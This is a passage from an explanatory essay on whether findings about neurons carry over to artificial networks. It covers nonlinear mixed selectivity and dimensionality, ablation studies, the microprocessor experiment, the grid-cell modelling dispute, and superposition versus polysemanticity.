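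If the third neuron instead fires at rate ab, it has nonlinear mixed selectivity. The readout a + b − 2ab, with a threshold of 0.5, then solves the problem.

| Breath (a) | Fruit (b) | a + b | ab | a + b − 2ab | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Eat |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Do not eat |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Do not eat |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Eat |

The product neuron lifts one of the four points out of the plane, so the points form a tetrahedron, and a flat surface can separate any of its corners from the rest.

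### Counting what a readout can do

Four conditions can be divided in 16 ways into those that make a readout fire and those that do not. A linear readout of a and b can produce 14 of these divisions, and adding the product neuron makes the other two possible. As the number of conditions grows, the divisions that need nonlinear mixing become the large majority.

This suggests a way to measure dimensionality. If N is the number of two-way divisions that a linear readout can make, then the dimensionality d is

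d = log₂ N

The formula is meant for experiments with many conditions and is only approximate with four. With c conditions there are 2ᶜ possible divisions, so the maximum dimensionality is c. Under pure or linear mixed selectivity, a variable with k values contributes at most k − 1 dimensions, and the readout's threshold adds one more overall, so two variables with ten values each give at most 19. Nonlinear mixing can reach 100, one for each combination. The neurons must also differ from one another, because a hundred copies of the product neuron add no more dimensions than one.

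Other definitions of dimensionality can give different answers for the same neurons. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues that activity can be high-dimensional and low-dimensional at once. Suppose the third neuron fires at only 0.1 × ab. Nearly all the variation in activity lies in a plane, so a researcher who counts the directions with large variation will find two. Yet a readout can still compute XOR by multiplying the third neuron's rate by −20, as long as that neuron isn't too noisy.

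### Mixed neurons in monkeys that remember two objects

Mattia Rigotti, Fusi, Miller and others published the main experimental test in 2013. They analyzed recordings of 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four objects and then one of the remaining three, with a delay after each. In some blocks of trials it then had to recognize whether a new sequence matched the first. In others it was shown three objects and had to look at the two from the sequence in the right order. The two tasks, four possible first objects and three possible second objects made 24 conditions.

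Many neurons mixed these variables nonlinearly. One, for example, responded to a particular object when it came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. To measure how much information these combinations carried, the researchers added noise to every neuron's responses so that its average was the same in both tasks. A decoder could still identify the task from the activity of the whole population. Its accuracy began at chance and rose as the monkey had more objects to remember.

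They then counted the divisions that a linear readout could make during the second delay. Pure selectivity would allow at most 8 dimensions: one for the task, three for each object and one for the threshold. Simulated pure neurons with realistic noise gave fewer than 8. The estimate for the recorded population reached the maximum of 24, which corresponds to all 16.8 million divisions. This estimate involves some extrapolation, because the researchers combined neurons from different sessions as if they had been recorded together and, for larger populations, added artificial neurons made by swapping the object labels on real ones.

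If the monkeys relied on this high dimensionality, it should fall when they make mistakes. The researchers tested this in the recall task, using 121 neurons with enough error trials. Dimensionality was close to the maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. A decoder could identify both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten what they saw. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the responses. It remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part and became negligible when they subtracted the nonlinear part.

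This is good evidence that nonlinear mixing accompanies success, but weaker evidence that it causes success. Rigotti and colleagues showed that neurons with strong nonlinear mixing are more sensitive to disturbances unrelated to the task, so a lapse of attention might weaken the nonlinear responses and independently cause the error. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar association in mice that combined two cues by an XOR rule to choose which way to turn. Cells in the retrosplenial cortex carried 86% less information about the XOR on error trials, although the cues were the same. Fusi and colleagues cite a drug experiment in which a moderate dose of amphetamine enhanced the high-dimensional part of prefrontal activity and a larger dose had the opposite effect. But amphetamine affects much else in the brain, so the experiment doesn't isolate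 the effect of mixing.

### Protection against noise

Mixing might be worthwhile even if no readout ever needed to compute XOR. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, calculated how well different codes withstand noise. Their stimuli have K features, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values, and the population has a neuron for every such combination. Order 1 is therefore pure selectivity. They define the energy of a response as the sum of the squared firing rates, and they measure how far apart the activity patterns are for the two stimuli that are hardest to distinguish. Writing C(K, O) for the number of ways to choose O features from K, they derive

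neurons = C(K, O) · nᴼ

energy = C(K, O)

(minimum distance)² = 2 · C(K − 1, O − 1)

(minimum distance)² / energy = 2O/K

The last line shows that more mixing gives more separation for the same energy. For example, suppose colour and shape have two values each. In the pure code, a red square activates the "red" neuron and the "square" neuron, using an energy of 2. In the mixed code, it activates only the "red square" neuron, using an energy of 1. In both codes, changing one feature silences one neuron and activates another, so the squared distance is 2. The mixed code therefore gives the same separation for half the energy, or 1.41 times the separation for the same energy.

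Errors become much rarer as the separation grows. Johnston and colleagues found that, in many cases, mixed codes make orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes that use the same number of spikes. But mixed codes need more neurons. Six features with ten values each need 60 neurons in a pure code, 1,500 in a mixed code of order 2 and a million in one of order 6. These mixed codes use more neurons than there are feature values, whereas superposition uses fewer.

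The errors that remain can also be larger. At the highest order, every stimulus is equally far from every other, so noise is as likely to turn a red square into a blue triangle as into a red triangle. In a pure code, the blue triangle is further from the red square than the red triangle is. The better code therefore depends on whether frequent small mistakes or rare large ones harm the animal more.

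### Discrimination against generalization

Proponents of this view acknowledge that high dimensionality also limits generalization. Suppose the mouse has one neuron for each of the four combinations of breath and fruit. A readout of these neurons can make all 16 divisions. But if it learns to detect strawberry breath from examples in which the fruit is always a banana, it adjusts the weights of only two neurons. Neither fires when the fruit is a strawberry, so the readout has to learn that case from scratch.

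The neurons a, b and ab avoid this problem. They also allow all 16 divisions, but a readout that relies on neuron a will detect strawberry breath whichever fruit is present. A population can therefore support both flexibility and generalization if it keeps the separate variables alongside their product. *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) places such arrangements between random patterns, which keep every distinction but generalize poorly, and a single dimension, which generalizes well but keeps only what one task needs. Some evidence suggests that brains use these intermediate arrangements. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and pre-frontal cortex* (Walters, 2020) describes work in which Silvia Bernardi and others, including Fusi and Rigotti, found task variables in a format that promotes generalization.

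It is less clear which neurons provide that format. Linear mixing would suit it, because each variable then has the same effect regardless of the others' values. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* links linearly mixed neurons to generalization in the amygdala and part of the cingulate cortex. But the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes linear mixing as only marginal in recordings.

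Noise creates a similar conflict, because a neuron should respond differently to different inputs but in the same way to noisy versions of one input. Omri Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013) studied this trade-off in a model where neurons mix their inputs through random connections. The balance depends on how sparse the activity is, meaning how few of the inputs each neuron responds to. In *Neural population coding*, Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015) explain that mixed codes can strike the best balance when they are also sparse. This helps reconcile high dimensionality with reports that a few neurons carry most of the information about a stimulus. The ideal sparseness varies with the task, however. In models of the cerebellum, smooth movement calls for denser activity than telling random stimuli apart.

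Some tasks don't benefit from high dimensionality. To judge which of two sounds is louder, a brain needs only the difference in loudness, and Fusi and colleagues point out that discarding everything else makes the judgement easier to learn from a few examples. Barrett and Miller (2026) emphasize compression more, describing the cortex as a system that reduces signals to fewer dimensions and loses detail that the brain must later infer. Fusi and colleagues had allowed for both compression and expansion, with the brain first removing irrelevant variables and then expanding the combinations of those that remain.

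### Choosing what to mix

No brain could mix all its variables together. Twenty variables that each take two values have 2²⁰ combinations, so a population would need about a million neurons to represent them all. Tye and colleagues point out that an animal rarely needs all its variables at once. If one task uses ten of them and another uses the other ten, 2¹⁰ + 2¹⁰ = 2,048 neurons are enough, provided that something selects the ten variables the current task needs.

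They propose that this depends partly on fixed connections and partly on two faster mechanisms. One is rhythmic activity. When a group of neurons and the neuron they project to receive the same rhythm, they all become easier to excite at the same moments, so the receiving neuron combines inputs from that group more readily than others. The other is neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how excitable neurons are. Neurons have different receptors, so a single chemical can bring some into a task and leave others out. Different branches of one neuron may also have different receptors, which would let the neuron change which inputs it combines.

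Experiments support parts of this proposal. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, dopamine strengthens signals about foot shocks and air puffs, but not sugar, in neurons that project to one region of the brainstem. It also suppresses neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens. This shows that a chemical can act selectively on neurons, but not that an animal uses the chemical to change which variables its neurons mix when it switches tasks.

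### Do neurons fall into categories?

Other neuroscientists doubt that mixing is the general rule. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* lists several alternatives to arbitrary mixtures. Neurons may encode only the quantities a decision requires, such as the value of an action, or they may switch roles when the context changes. Some circuits may specialize in a computation that many tasks share.

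The debate was heated enough to fill a conference session in 2023, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*. Supporters of specialization cited neurons in visual cortex that respond to movement in one direction, and a 2019 *Nature* paper by Junya Hirokawa and others on neurons in rat frontal cortex that encode variables such as confidence and reward. Their opponents replied that the quieter cells, which single electrodes tend to miss, respond to a range of things.

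To get around this problem, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, used recordings of more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of mouse cortex, all made while the mice did the same task, turning a wheel to centre an image on a screen. They measured how strongly each neuron responded to each variable and checked whether the neurons in a region formed distinct clusters. Neurons in the primary sensory areas did. In other regions the response patterns varied continuously, although their distribution differed recognizably between regions. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Fusi, one of its senior authors, called specialized neurons exceptions rather than the rule in the Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*.

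The data are much broader than those behind earlier claims, but they come from one species and one fairly simple task. Posani and colleagues also found that dimensionality was close to its maximum in every region, including the sensory areas where neurons do form clusters. It is thus a separate question whether neurons that fall into categories also mix variables nonlinearly. For example, the neurons in a category might all respond to the same kind of combination of variables.

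Whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on the observer, as with polysemanticity. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. The neuron is mixed if an experimenter treats the two as separate variables and pure otherwise. Dimensionality depends less on such choices, which is one reason supporters of this view prefer to study whole populations.

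One reason for a brain to represent variables in separate neurons is that this can save energy. Suppose one neuron fires at rate a and another at rate b, and each variable is 0 or 1 equally often. Their average energy, again the sum of squared rates, is 1. Now rotate the code by 45°, so that the neurons fire at (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. All the distances between conditions stay the same, so a linear readout can do exactly what it could before. But the second rate is now sometimes negative. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so about 0.71 has to be added to that rate in every condition, which raises the average energy to 1.5. James Whittington and others have built a theory of specialized cells on constraints of this kind. The argument applies to linear mixing, which uses more energy and gives the readout nothing new. It does not conflict with the result of Johnston and colleagues, because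 nonlinear mixing changes the distances.

### From random mixing to a single rule

Both sides may be right about different stages of learning. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys from the first session of a new task. A monkey saw a blue or green colour and then a square or a diamond. Blue with a square and green with a diamond led to a reward, and the other two pairs did not, so only the XOR of colour and shape predicted the outcome. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still. As they learned, on trials that would bring no reward, they increasingly looked away early.

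At first a decoder could read the colour, the shape and the XOR from the population, and the neurons' selectivity was statistically indistinguishable from random mixing. After about five weeks, overall dimensionality and information about colour and shape had declined, but information about the XOR had not. The neurons had moved towards what Wójcik and colleagues call minimal selectivity, in which cells respond only to the variable that matters for the task. Artificial networks they trained on the same task, with a penalty for high activity, also ended up with minimal selectivity.

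The XOR signal might simply reflect an expectation of reward. To address this, the researchers ran a second experiment with two new colours that followed the same rule, and examined activity before the shape appeared, when a monkey could not yet know the outcome. At first, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not distinguish the new colours in a consistent way (correlation −0.15). By the end they did (0.37), and a decoder that had learned the rule from one pair of colours worked on the other.

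These findings count against the idea that prefrontal neurons always keep as many combinations available as possible. They count less against the idea that nonlinear mixing is useful, because a neuron that signals the XOR combines colour and shape nonlinearly. The diversity of the mixtures declined with learning. Tye and colleagues had anticipated something similar when they wrote that a network trained for one task may need only a few specific nonlinear neurons, and that high dimensionality is useful when an animal must switch between many tasks.

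That may also explain the contrast with the 2013 experiment, whose monkeys had learned their task in parts and kept alternating between recognition and recall. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that such training favours high dimensionality, but they could not test this because their own monkeys learned only one rule. A study of animals with several tasks, described in Rediff's *Unlocking Brain's Flexibility* (2026), found clusters of prefrontal neurons that perform the same computation in different tasks, whether they store sensory information or a plan of action. Such neurons may specialise in a computation while still having mixed selectivity for the variables that an experimenter records.

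## The view that resemblance does not establish a shared mechanism

Researchers usually infer what a neuron does from when it fires, whether they describe neurons as feature detectors or as useful mixtures. Sceptics distrust this inference, especially when it rests on a neuron and an artificial unit firing in similar conditions. They accept that such similarities exist but argue that systems that work quite differently could also show them. Some of their best evidence comes from applying neuroscience methods to machines that people already understand.

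### Neuroscience applied to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip from the era of the Apple I and the Atari games console. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Engineers can explain this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers in small stores called registers, using circuits such as adders. Jonas and Kording asked whether standard analyses of brain data would lead to that explanation.

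They began with lesions, disabling each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped only one. The rest, nearly half, had no effect. No transistor on the chip is specialized for Donkey Kong, although a researcher might conclude from these results that some of the 186 are. Each of the 186 belongs to a simple general circuit that only one game happened to need during start-up. The lesions showed which transistors were necessary but not what those transistors did.

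For tuning curves, Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, some with a single smooth peak like those of visual neurons. Yet none of the five they show was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. They suspect the tuning arose because different stages of the game differed both in brightness and in what the chip was computing.

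They also applied a form of dimensionality reduction closely related to dictionary learning, but with only six patterns and no negative amounts. They chose six because it gave the most interpretable results, and compared the patterns with 25 known signals in the chip. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but knowing about them isn't enough to work out that the chip adds numbers, or how.

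The lesion result shows that even an intervention can be uninformative if nobody has predicted its specific effect. A transistor whose removal stops Donkey Kong could have almost any role in the chip. A hypothesis about an adder would allow a more specific prediction, such as which sums the chip will get wrong.

Jonas and Kording caution against generalizing from processors to brains. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and brains are noisier and more redundant. They also tested fairly naive uses of the methods, on a chip that was only starting games. They say that lesions would be much more meaningful if they could control exactly which code the chip was running. Physiologists often have that kind of control over the stimulus. For example, showing lines at random orientations prevents the kind of coincidence that probably produced the transistors' tuning to brightness.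 The study shows that these methods can mislead, but not how often they do so in well-designed brain experiments.

### Deleting selective units

Artificial networks allow a more direct test of whether clear tuning is a sign of importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective each unit in three image classifiers was for one class of images, using an index adapted from neuroscience:

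selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average activity for all other classes. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0. If the averages are 3 for cats and 1 for the rest, the score is 0.5. Morcos and colleagues then set each unit's activity to zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

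Selective units were no more important than others. In a network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from deletion was only 0.095. In one that classified small colour photographs, it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly because of the early layers. Selective units were also no more important in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. The review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) contrasted this result with neuroscientists' interest in clearly tuned cells. Morcos and colleagues themselves linked the result to work on mixed selectivity.

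Later studies qualified that 2018 result. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately and found that some units matter a great deal for a few classes. An overall average can hide this. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and deleting a unit lowers accuracy on just one of them by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. The study also found that units were more specialized for particular classes than random directions in the space of activities, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy.

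*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes other deletion studies with conflicting results. In some, deleting units selective for line orientation or for features of language did more harm than deleting less selective ones. In another, deleting a well-known unit that tracked the sentiment of reviews made little difference. One possible reason is redundancy. If two units carry the same signal, deleting either one may do nothing, although deleting both would do serious harm. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos therefore changed the training instead, adding a term that discouraged units from becoming selective for classes. The networks did not need much class selectivity, and some improved with less of it.

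These experiments tested selectivity for whole classes, such as dogs, and Morcos and colleagues warned that the results might not extend to features such as fur. They also don't count against superposition, which implies that single units are often a poor guide to the features a network uses. But they do undermine a common step in comparisons with brains. If a neuron and a unit both respond clearly to the same thing, it doesn't follow that either system relies much on that response.

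### Hypotheses that could fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argue that the field had relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures. Their main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and others replaced all of a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. They looked convincing because people also find edges important, regardless of what the network was doing. Researchers can run the same control on sparse autoencoders by training them on a network with random weights.

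Another risk is that an image synthesized to excite a unit may look nothing like the unit's typical inputs. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to random visual noise. Optimization may produce a plain grey square, because grey is the centre of the distribution. Suppose each noise image has 10,000 pixels that vary independently around grey with a standard deviation of 1. Its distance from the grey square is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, which is nearly always close to 100, so almost no real noise image lies near the grey square.

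Their remedy is to state hypotheses that an experiment could contradict. They show how to strengthen one in stages.

| Strength | Hypothesis about a network | What limits or strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective units are the foundation of how it works. | No result could contradict a word as vague as "foundation". |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective units should exist. | They might exist even if selectivity is unimportant, and some would exist by chance. |
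| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, deleting selective units should reduce accuracy. | This predicts the result of an intervention, but doesn't test a rival explanation. |
| Strong | Deleting curve-selective units should reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions across many units, deleting those should do more harm. | The two explanations predict different results. |

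Many comparisons between brains and networks, such as the one between concept cells and CLIP's units, reach only the second row.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Leavitt and Morcos's standard to more recent methods. According to the paper, hypotheses in mechanistic interpretability are more often falsifiable than those in the work Leavitt and Morcos criticized, but only weakly to moderately so. A fully falsifiable claim would need a stable component to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure, and the paper argues that current causal methods don't yet meet these requirements.

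### Grid cells in networks that navigate

Researchers have scrutinized one supposed transfer, involving grid cells, unusually thoroughly. These cells, in a brain region called the medial entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal is at any of the places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. They belong to groups called modules, within which the lattices have the same spacing and orientation but different positions. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Physiologists reported grid cells in 2005 and soon connected them with path integration, which is keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. The neighbouring hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is at one or several locations.

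From 2018 onwards, several groups reported that networks trained on path integration develop grid-like units. This looked like good evidence for universality, because networks trained on the animal's task seemed to reach the animal's solution. The network receives a simulated animal's velocity at each step and estimates the animal's position. Training compares this estimate with a target, which researchers can encode in various ways, such as a pair of coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells.

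Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 such networks with different designs and targets. Most learned to track position to within 10 centimetres in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though one grid-like unit was enough for a network to count as a possible success. Networks trained to output coordinates did not develop grids, and neither did networks trained to output the activity of simulated place cells with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) response. Grids appeared when each simulated place cell also had a ring of inhibition around its peak, which real place cells lack, and then only for particular versions of that shape.

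One can see why the ring matters by treating the target as a mixture of waves. Let the peak have height αE and width σE, and the wider inhibition have height αI and width σI. In one dimension, and leaving out a constant, the strength of a wave with frequency k is

S(k) = αE σE exp(−σE²k²/2) − αI σI exp(−σI²k²/2)

Without inhibition, the second term disappears and S is largest at k = 0, which is not a repeating pattern. With inhibition, if the heights are 1 and 0.5 and the widths are 10 and 20 centimetres, the two terms cancel at k = 0 and the strongest wave repeats about every 65 centimetres. Doubling both widths doubles this distance to about 131 centimetres. Training favours hidden units that capture the strongest waves in the target, so the choice of target already determines the preferred spacing. In two dimensions, waves in three directions can combine to form a hexagonal lattice.

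The simulations supported this account. The target width that Schaeffer and colleagues chose determined the grid spacing, and a network typically produced one module instead of several. When they gave the simulated place cells varied widths and multiple firing locations, as real ones have, the grids disappeared but the networks still tracked position well. In a dense search of targets with a suitable ring, which theory predicted should work, one run out of 1,086 beat the standard grid-forming target, and two repeats of that run with different random seeds did poorly. The researchers concluded that such networks would almost certainly not have led anyone to predict grid cells before physiologists found them.

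### The modellers' replies

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) make a substantial case for the models in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They openly treat the inhibitory surround as essential, presenting it as one of two simple biological constraints. The other is that firing rates cannot be negative. With both constraints, three different kinds of network developed hexagonal grids, including one that doesn't perform path integration. Their theory also explains why ruling out negative rates favours hexagonal lattices over square ones. Deleting the most grid-like units from a trained network removed much more information about position than deleting irregular ones.

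The modellers also replied to the 2022 criticism. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe and contest that reply in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They say the modellers took the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and answered that their theory already explained the new results. The modellers reported that grids survived when the target's width varied from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues responded that grids were still highly sensitive to width between 8 and 20 centimetres, and that their real objection was to crediting path integration for grids that the target had introduced. The modellers had also released code that produced square lattices from Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices depended on randomly switching off many units during training and on particular learning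 settings. Other settings removed the lattices without harming path integration.

The two sides therefore agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Sorscher and colleagues say that the existence of grid cells does not imply path integration, since their theory also covers networks that do no integration. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the inhibitory surround is a reasonable assumption about biology or one that builds in the result it is supposed to explain.

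Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the dispute and side partly with each camp. They don't think the need for fine-tuning rules out the theory, because the brain could use the right parameters, but they consider the unobserved shape of the place cells a more serious problem. They also point out that training on targets of this kind without path integration yields grids in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which animals do not have. Adding path integration to the training aligns the grids. Path integration may therefore explain why the cells in a module share an orientation, even if it does not explain the lattice by itself. They argue that several aligned modules emerge when a theory combines path integration with a precise code for position, low energy use and non-negative firing rates.

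Other simulations don't settle the matter. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), units resembling grid cells and place cells developed together for every random seed, even without an explicit motion signal, as long as successive observations changed smoothly. Grid-like units may therefore be less fragile than the 2022 experiments suggest, but networks can evidently develop them without integrating velocity. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed units from a trained network and found that those with band-like firing patterns were crucial for path integration, while the grid units were not. This conflicts with the deletion result of Sorscher and colleagues, so it is unclear what grid units contribute even in artificial networks.

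Better evidence about real grid cells comes from experiments and from models with connections designed by hand. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in mice in which removing a type of glutamate receptor disrupted grid cells, spared other cells that encode space, and impaired path integration. The hand-designed models predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship in different environments and behavioural states, and recordings confirmed this. This is a tested prediction in the sense used earlier, but it came from a theory of the circuit, not from a network that learned to navigate.

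### Predicting activity without sharing a mechanism

Another argument for trained networks is that they predict neural recordings well. Sorscher and colleagues used the units of their network to predict how 778 neurons in rats would fire at different locations. The network did almost as well as neurons from another animal, and much better than a set of perfectly regular grids. But the researchers also tested artificial cells with random firing patterns that matched only the averages and correlations of the real ones. These did about as well as the trained network, so a high score on this test does not show that a model navigates.

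Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such scores depend partly on how varied a network's activity is. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the activity along its main directions, a common measure of its effective dimensionality is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Dimensionality measured this way is 4 for four equal variances, but only about 1.6 for variances of 10, 1, 1 and 1. A regression has more varied activity to draw on in the first case, whatever the network computes. In a small comparison of network designs, Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2022 that those with higher dimensionality better predicted recordings from the entorhinal cortex. Two other groups found a similar relationship for vision in monkeys and hearing in humans. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that their correlation was not yet strong evidence, and it doesn't rule out that better models of the brain also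 happen to have more varied activity.

In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and others made a related argument about vision, that tests based on predicting responses to collections of photographs do not establish which properties of the photographs produce the predictions. Suppose a neuron responds to round shapes and a unit responds to fur. If all the round objects in the photographs are furry and nothing else is, the unit will predict the neuron perfectly. Testing both on a billiard ball and a furry box would reveal the difference. Bowers and his co-authors wanted more experiments that vary one property at a time, and pointed to many psychological findings that networks fail to reproduce. Some modellers replied that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failures of current networks are a reason to build and compare better ones. This is a fair defence of the research programme,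 but it doesn't make a high prediction score stronger evidence of a shared mechanism.

Two systems with different objectives can arrive at the same solution, so matching responses do not show what the brain is optimizing. A network trained on the brain's own task may also solve it differently, because one objective can have many solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues allow that some agreement is likely across whole populations of neurons, since any system that finds ripe apples in photographs will need some representation of round red objects. But there are countless ways to distribute that representation over individual neurons, and they see no general reason for evolution and training to arrive at the same one. If they are right, comparisons between single neurons and single units are the least likely to succeed, except where the task allows very few ways to distribute the representation.

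### Comparing systems at three levels

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes that researchers analyze brains and artificial networks at the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels, using different tools for each. The levels are what problem a system solves, what representations and procedures it uses, and how its physical parts carry these out. Separating them makes it easier to state what a comparison has established, as the grid-cell dispute illustrates.

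| Level | Question | Evidence on grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Computation and behaviour | What problem does the system solve? | Animals and trained networks can both track position from their own movements. |
| Algorithm and representation | What information does it use, and in what steps? | Both can use a periodic code, but many networks succeed without one, and those that have one often lack several modules. |
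| Implementation | Which parts carry out the steps? | Connections inferred from spike timing match a pattern that hand-designed models require. |

The framework doesn't specify how close a match must be, so each level still needs controls like those that revealed the flaws in saliency maps. It does help prevent a match at one level from being mistaken for a match at another. For example, a chip with entirely different circuits from the microprocessor's could run Donkey Kong, and the microprocessor's own transistors run both Donkey Kong and Space Invaders.

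## Whether mixed selectivity in cortex is superposition

Researchers who study artificial networks often read mixed selectivity as a sign of superposition. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) says that "mixed selectivity" is neuroscientists' usual name for polysemanticity. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues go further in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), inferring from reports of mixed selectivity that the cortex "may also encode meaningful features in superposition". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) claims only that the behaviour of artificial networks is analogous to distributed representation in brains.

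Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) say in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that superposition typically produces mixed selectivity. They are probably right, but mixed selectivity doesn't imply superposition, because neurons can have mixed selectivity for other reasons.

### Rows and columns

Liu and colleagues define superposition with one equation. In the notation of the toy networks, it is

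y = Wz

The list y holds the activities of m neurons, and z holds the strengths of n features, with n greater than m. W is a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each feature. In the example below, a negative number in W means the feature lowers the neuron's firing rate below its baseline.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

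Mixed selectivity is a property of a row, and neuron 1 has it because several entries in its row are nonzero. Superposition is a property of the columns, which are the feature directions and lie 120° apart in this example. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU readout, like the one for the pentagon, exactly recovers any of the three features if that feature is the only one present. If all three are present at the same strength, their effects cancel and the neurons fire as if no feature were present.

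If we delete the third column, neuron 1 still responds to two features, but features no longer outnumber neurons. A physiologist who recorded only from neuron 1 could not tell from its mixed responses whether features outnumbered neurons.

The equation also predicts that each neuron mixes its features linearly, because it adds up their contributions. Recordings mostly show nonlinear mixing, but this need not rule out superposition. Real neurons have thresholds, which can make a plain sum look nonlinear in the recorded firing rates. The features might also be combinations of the experimenter's chosen variables rather than the variables themselves.

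### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemanticity is something one observes in a unit, whereas superposition is a proposed explanation of it. There are several other explanations.

The simplest is the rotated code described earlier, in which the features are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the units. Because each unit applies its own nonlinear function, this misalignment can cause errors when features occur together, which can lead training to align the features with the units. If two features seldom occur together, such errors are rare, so training does little to correct the misalignment.

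Some computations also call for mixtures. A small network can multiply x by y using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6. Units that help approximate the first square respond when either x or y is large, so an observer who varied one input at a time would call them polysemantic. But the problem has only two dimensions, so the network doesn't need superposition.

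Features also may not correspond to directions. In InceptionV1, multiplying all the activity in one layer by a constant changes the meaning of the activity in later layers, which is surprising if only direction matters. If features don't correspond to directions, units could respond to many things for reasons that y = Wz does not describe.

A network could even memorize a list of items by giving each an arbitrary binary number, as in the earlier example of four neurons and sixteen coloured shapes. Each neuron then responds to about half of the items, which may have nothing in common. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) regards this as maximal superposition because he counts each coloured shape as a feature. Someone who counts only properties that several items share, such as being red, would say the code has no meaningful features.

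Finally, units can become polysemantic by accident. Shi and colleagues note that this happens even in networks with spare capacity. They also cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and others, which found that the inputs that most excite a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those that most excite a trained unit. A unit's apparent meanings are therefore weak evidence about how the network stores its features. Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributes to polysemanticity in a trained network, where every weight is available, and measuring it in cortex will be harder.

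### What counts as a feature

Suppose a neuron fires only when an animal both sees a face (a) and hears a voice (b), where a and b are each 0 or 1. Its rate is the product ab. An experimenter who varies a and b will say that the neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity. But if we add "face with voice" as a third feature, so that z = (a, b, ab), the neuron is purely selective, because it responds only to that feature.

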